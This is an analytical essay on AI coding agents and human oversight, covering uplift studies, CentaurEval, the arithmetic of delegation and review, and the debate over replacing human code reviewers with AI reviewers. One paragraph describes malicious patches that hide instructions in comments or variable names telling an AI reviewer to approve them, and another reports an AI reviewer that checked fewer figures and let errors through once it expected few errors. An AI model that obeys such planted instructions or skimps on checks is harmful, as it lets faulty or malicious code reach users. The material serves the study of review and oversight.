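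A larger version would not be very expensive. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using a fixed set of tasks, estimating how long each would take without AI, and measuring only how long it takes with AI. One example is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours for a programmer in 2022. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists. The weak point is the estimate of unaided time, because the calculated speedup depends on it.

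### People, agents and pairs on the same kinds of task

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used 45 task templates in software development, machine learning and data science, with vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. Each of 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with up to an hour per task. Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, also worked alone on 450 tasks made from the same templates. The study graded all attempts with hidden tests.

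| Condition | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% (3 of 450) | 0.23–1.94% |
| Agent, with a person fixing only procedural failures | 2.89% (13 of 450) | 1.70–4.88% |
| People alone | 18.89% (17 of 90) | 12.1–28.2% |
| People with the agent | 31.11% (28 of 90) | 22.5–41.3% |

People passed 11 more tasks with the agent than without it. Both people and the agent contributed more than corrections. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the agent suggested.

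Luo and colleagues kept only templates on which agents nearly always failed, so the agent's own score is little evidence of how agents perform in general. They kept a template if the baseline model passed no more than 5% of its tasks and every other model tested passed no more than 10%. The experiment therefore shows that people and agents together can solve some tasks that agents alone can't, but it doesn't measure how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

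The pairs also used more tokens, averaging 2.2 million per task compared with 0.5 million for the agent alone. Giving the agent more attempts would probably not have closed the gap in scores, since ten attempts raised its score only to 3.11%. The participants were students and recent graduates, so an experienced engineer might have gained either more or less from the same tool.

Tasks chosen because they need a person may not need one for long, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes a study that began in August 2025 and also used tasks that still required a person at the time. The researchers later gave a coding agent their written descriptions of three tasks, and report that it completed them in about 7, 12 and 21 minutes. Experiments like CentaurEval's therefore have to be repeated with each generation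 of models before anyone can apply the results to current ones.

How much a person adds also depends on the person. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tested question answering, not engineering. GPT-4o alone scored 71%, which was better than the average person, but people using it did better still. Those who worked well with the AI on questions it could answer also tended to do so on questions it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80). The researchers attribute this to skill in questioning the AI, checking for errors and knowing when to rely on it.

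### When delegation saves human time

An agent doesn't have to succeed every time to be worth using. Suppose a repair to the backup program takes a person 240 minutes. Briefing an agent takes 15 minutes and reviewing its patch takes 40. If the patch is wrong, the person discards it and does the whole job by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected human time in minutes is

15 + 40 + (1 − p) × 240

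Delegation saves time if this is less than 240, which means that p must be above 55/240, or 23%.

| Success rate | Expected human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 271 minutes | −31 minutes |
| 23% | 240 minutes | 0 |
| 50% | 175 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 80% | 103 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 100% | 55 minutes | 185 minutes |

Even an agent that never failed would make the person only 4.4 times as fast, because briefing and review still take 55 minutes.

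*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses the same kind of calculation, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the output and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. Review took 109 minutes on average, which would raise the threshold in the backup example to 52%. According to Lijo, OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the paper reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 when review and redoing are included.

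Errors that the reviewer misses raise the threshold too. If H is the time by hand, B the briefing, R the review and F the average cost of a failure, delegation pays when

p > 1 − (H − B − R) / F

In the first example, F is 240 minutes because the reviewer catches every failure and redoes the work. If the reviewer misses 20% of failures and each of those takes 600 minutes to fix later, F becomes 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 600, or 312 minutes. The table shows how such changes affect the result.

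| Change to the example | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Review takes 80 minutes | 40% |
| Reviewer misses 20% of failures, costing 600 minutes each | 41% |
| Both of these | 54% |
| Reviewer misses 20% of failures, costing 2,400 minutes each | 72% |
| A failed patch takes 120 minutes to repair | 0% |

Whether delegation saves time depends heavily on whether people have to start again after a bad draft. In the last row, a bad draft still halves the remaining work, so delegation saves time even when no draft is acceptable as it stands. The other rows assume that people make no lasting mistakes when they work by hand. If they do make such mistakes, the threshold is lower.

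Missed errors make delegation look faster, so they are easy to overlook. At a 50% success rate, a reviewer who catches every failure spends an average of 175 minutes per task. A reviewer who misses a fifth of the failures spends 151 minutes, but the missed errors can later cause someone to lose a backup. Lijo therefore recommends reporting time saved together with the number of extra errors that reach users.

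Having the agent try again can take less time than doing the work by hand. A second attempt takes another 40 minutes of review, so it is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 17%. But a second attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the first. In most sets of repeated runs on METR's time-horizon tasks, either every run succeeded or every run failed, so a failure suggests that the task is beyond the agent.

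The reviewer also has to decide how long to keep looking for errors. Lijo models this with an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing one loses 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile unless fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a reviewer who checks for the ideal length of time misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts however good the model is, because a better model leads to less checking. A reviewer who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes of checking per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a team would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

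### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most review. Reviewers look for defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and Monperrus thinks agents can now do all of this more cheaply. Monperrus also thinks that having an agent write code and a person approve it is a dead end, because people can't keep up with the volume and end up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests.

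The argument about volume is well supported. Monperrus cites evidence that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on review. If a team produces ten times as much code, reading it with the same care would take all their working hours or more. The same pressure is visible in practice at Bun, which has thousands of open pull requests, and in Linux, where the memory-management reviewer stopped offering general reviews of patches.

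The claim that human review provides no real assurance is weaker. Monperrus's main source for it is a 2015 article about Microsoft, written before coding agents existed. When METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, they rejected about half. Careful reviewers can therefore find many problems that tests miss, though METR's maintainers did not face a growing backlog of changes to review.

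Monperrus's evidence for the agents' ability is also incomplete. Monperrus points out that the best agents solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but SWE-bench measures whether agents can write a patch that passes tests, not whether they can find what is wrong with one. Monperrus also cites studies in which automated reviewers wrote comments about as good as those of trained people, but the paper has no new experiment on what happens when a project removes its human reviewers.

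Replacing human reviewers is riskier if the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it make the same mistakes. Monperrus accepts this and suggests requiring approval from several AI reviewers, possibly based on different models. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of faults independently, all three miss only 0.8%. But if half of the faults each one misses are faults that none of them can detect, together they miss just over 10%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. A person who notices half of those shared faults would bring the total down to about 5%, even if they are worse than the AI reviewers at finding everything else.

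Requiring all three reviewers to agree also blocks more good changes. If each one independently objects to 5% of good changes, at least one will object to 14% of them.

An AI reviewer, like a person, can also become careless when it expects few errors. Lijo had one check drafts of business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. This single experiment tested one model and did not involve code, but it suggests that automatic review can also become a formality.

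Someone can also submit malicious code with instructions hidden in a comment or variable name that tell an AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus calls this a new kind of attack with no complete defence. Open-source projects are particularly exposed because anyone can send them a patch.

### Who answers for a change

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. Agents would approve everything else, but refer whatever they found uncertain or risky to a person. This is less radical than the paper's title, but it depends on sorting the changes correctly. The rounding error that Torvalds fixed in August was in a single line, and an agent could easily have classed that line as routine. An agent that misses a fault is also unlikely to see that the change is risky. If a person does the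 sorting instead, they still have to look at every change.

A person can be responsible for work without having read it. The owner of an automatic review system could answer for everything it approves, as a manufacturer answers for products that no employee has inspected individually. Users would then have someone to hold liable, but not necessarily anyone who could explain or repair a fault.

Monperrus expects agents to fill this gap by explaining and documenting each change. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online experiment, gives reason to doubt this. People who used coding agents wrote more accurate code at first, but they understood it less well and were no more accurate when they had to extend it. Novices with agents matched experts' accuracy but not their understanding. The experiment tested people who wrote code with an agent, not teams that had stopped reviewing, so it doesn't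 directly refute Monperrus. But using an agent evidently didn't give these people the understanding they would need to maintain the code. Monperrus also acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests mentoring and pair programming to replace them.

### Communication and checking as the bottleneck

Wang, Yang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same overload. They think agents can already write plausible code, and that their usefulness now depends on whether people can explain what they want, check the result and redirect the agent. They also want agents to remember what they learn about a user and a project. They propose measuring these abilities directly. For example, an agent's output would count as easy to verify if people usually judged it correctly.

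In the backup example, the success rate determines whether they are right about the bottleneck. At 30%, redoing failed work takes 168 of the expected 223 minutes, so a more capable agent would help most. At 95%, briefing and review take 55 of the expected 67 minutes, so a more capable agent would save very little time. At 77%, redoing failed work takes as long as briefing and review.

In October, agents succeeded without help on fewer than half of OpenAI's own two- to eight-hour research tasks. With the figures in the example, failures would still take more time than briefing and review. But some of those failures were probably misunderstandings, which better communication could prevent. Wang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which an agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user corrects it, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding. On a benchmark, this counts as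 a lack of ability even if the agent could easily have written what the user wanted.

Their evidence on checking agents' work is more direct. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches are consistently longer than the human fixes, so reviewers have more to read. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of the developers who used AI tools did not trust the output. Neither finding shows that training agents to collaborate would save more time than making them more capable. They call their main claim a hypothesis and have not tested it experimentally.

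Lijo's model supports their emphasis on checking. As long as drafts need checking, a more accurate agent only saves the reviewer time, whereas making errors easier to find also reduces the number that reach users. For the backup program, an agent could supply a short test in which the old code truncates the file and the new code restores it correctly. Such a test would help a human reviewer as much as an automatic one, so Monperrus would have reason to want it too.

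Wang and colleagues also address the objection that better agents will soon make human involvement unnecessary. They reply that people will spend less time writing code and more time specifying and evaluating it, because some decisions are personal or depend on information that only one person or organisation has. Their reply is convincing for some kinds of help but not for others. Agents increasingly don't need hints about where a fault is, and a good test suite can replace many corrections. But the people who will need the backup have to decide whether the backup program should stop at a damaged file or skip it and continue, even though an agent can implement and test both versions.
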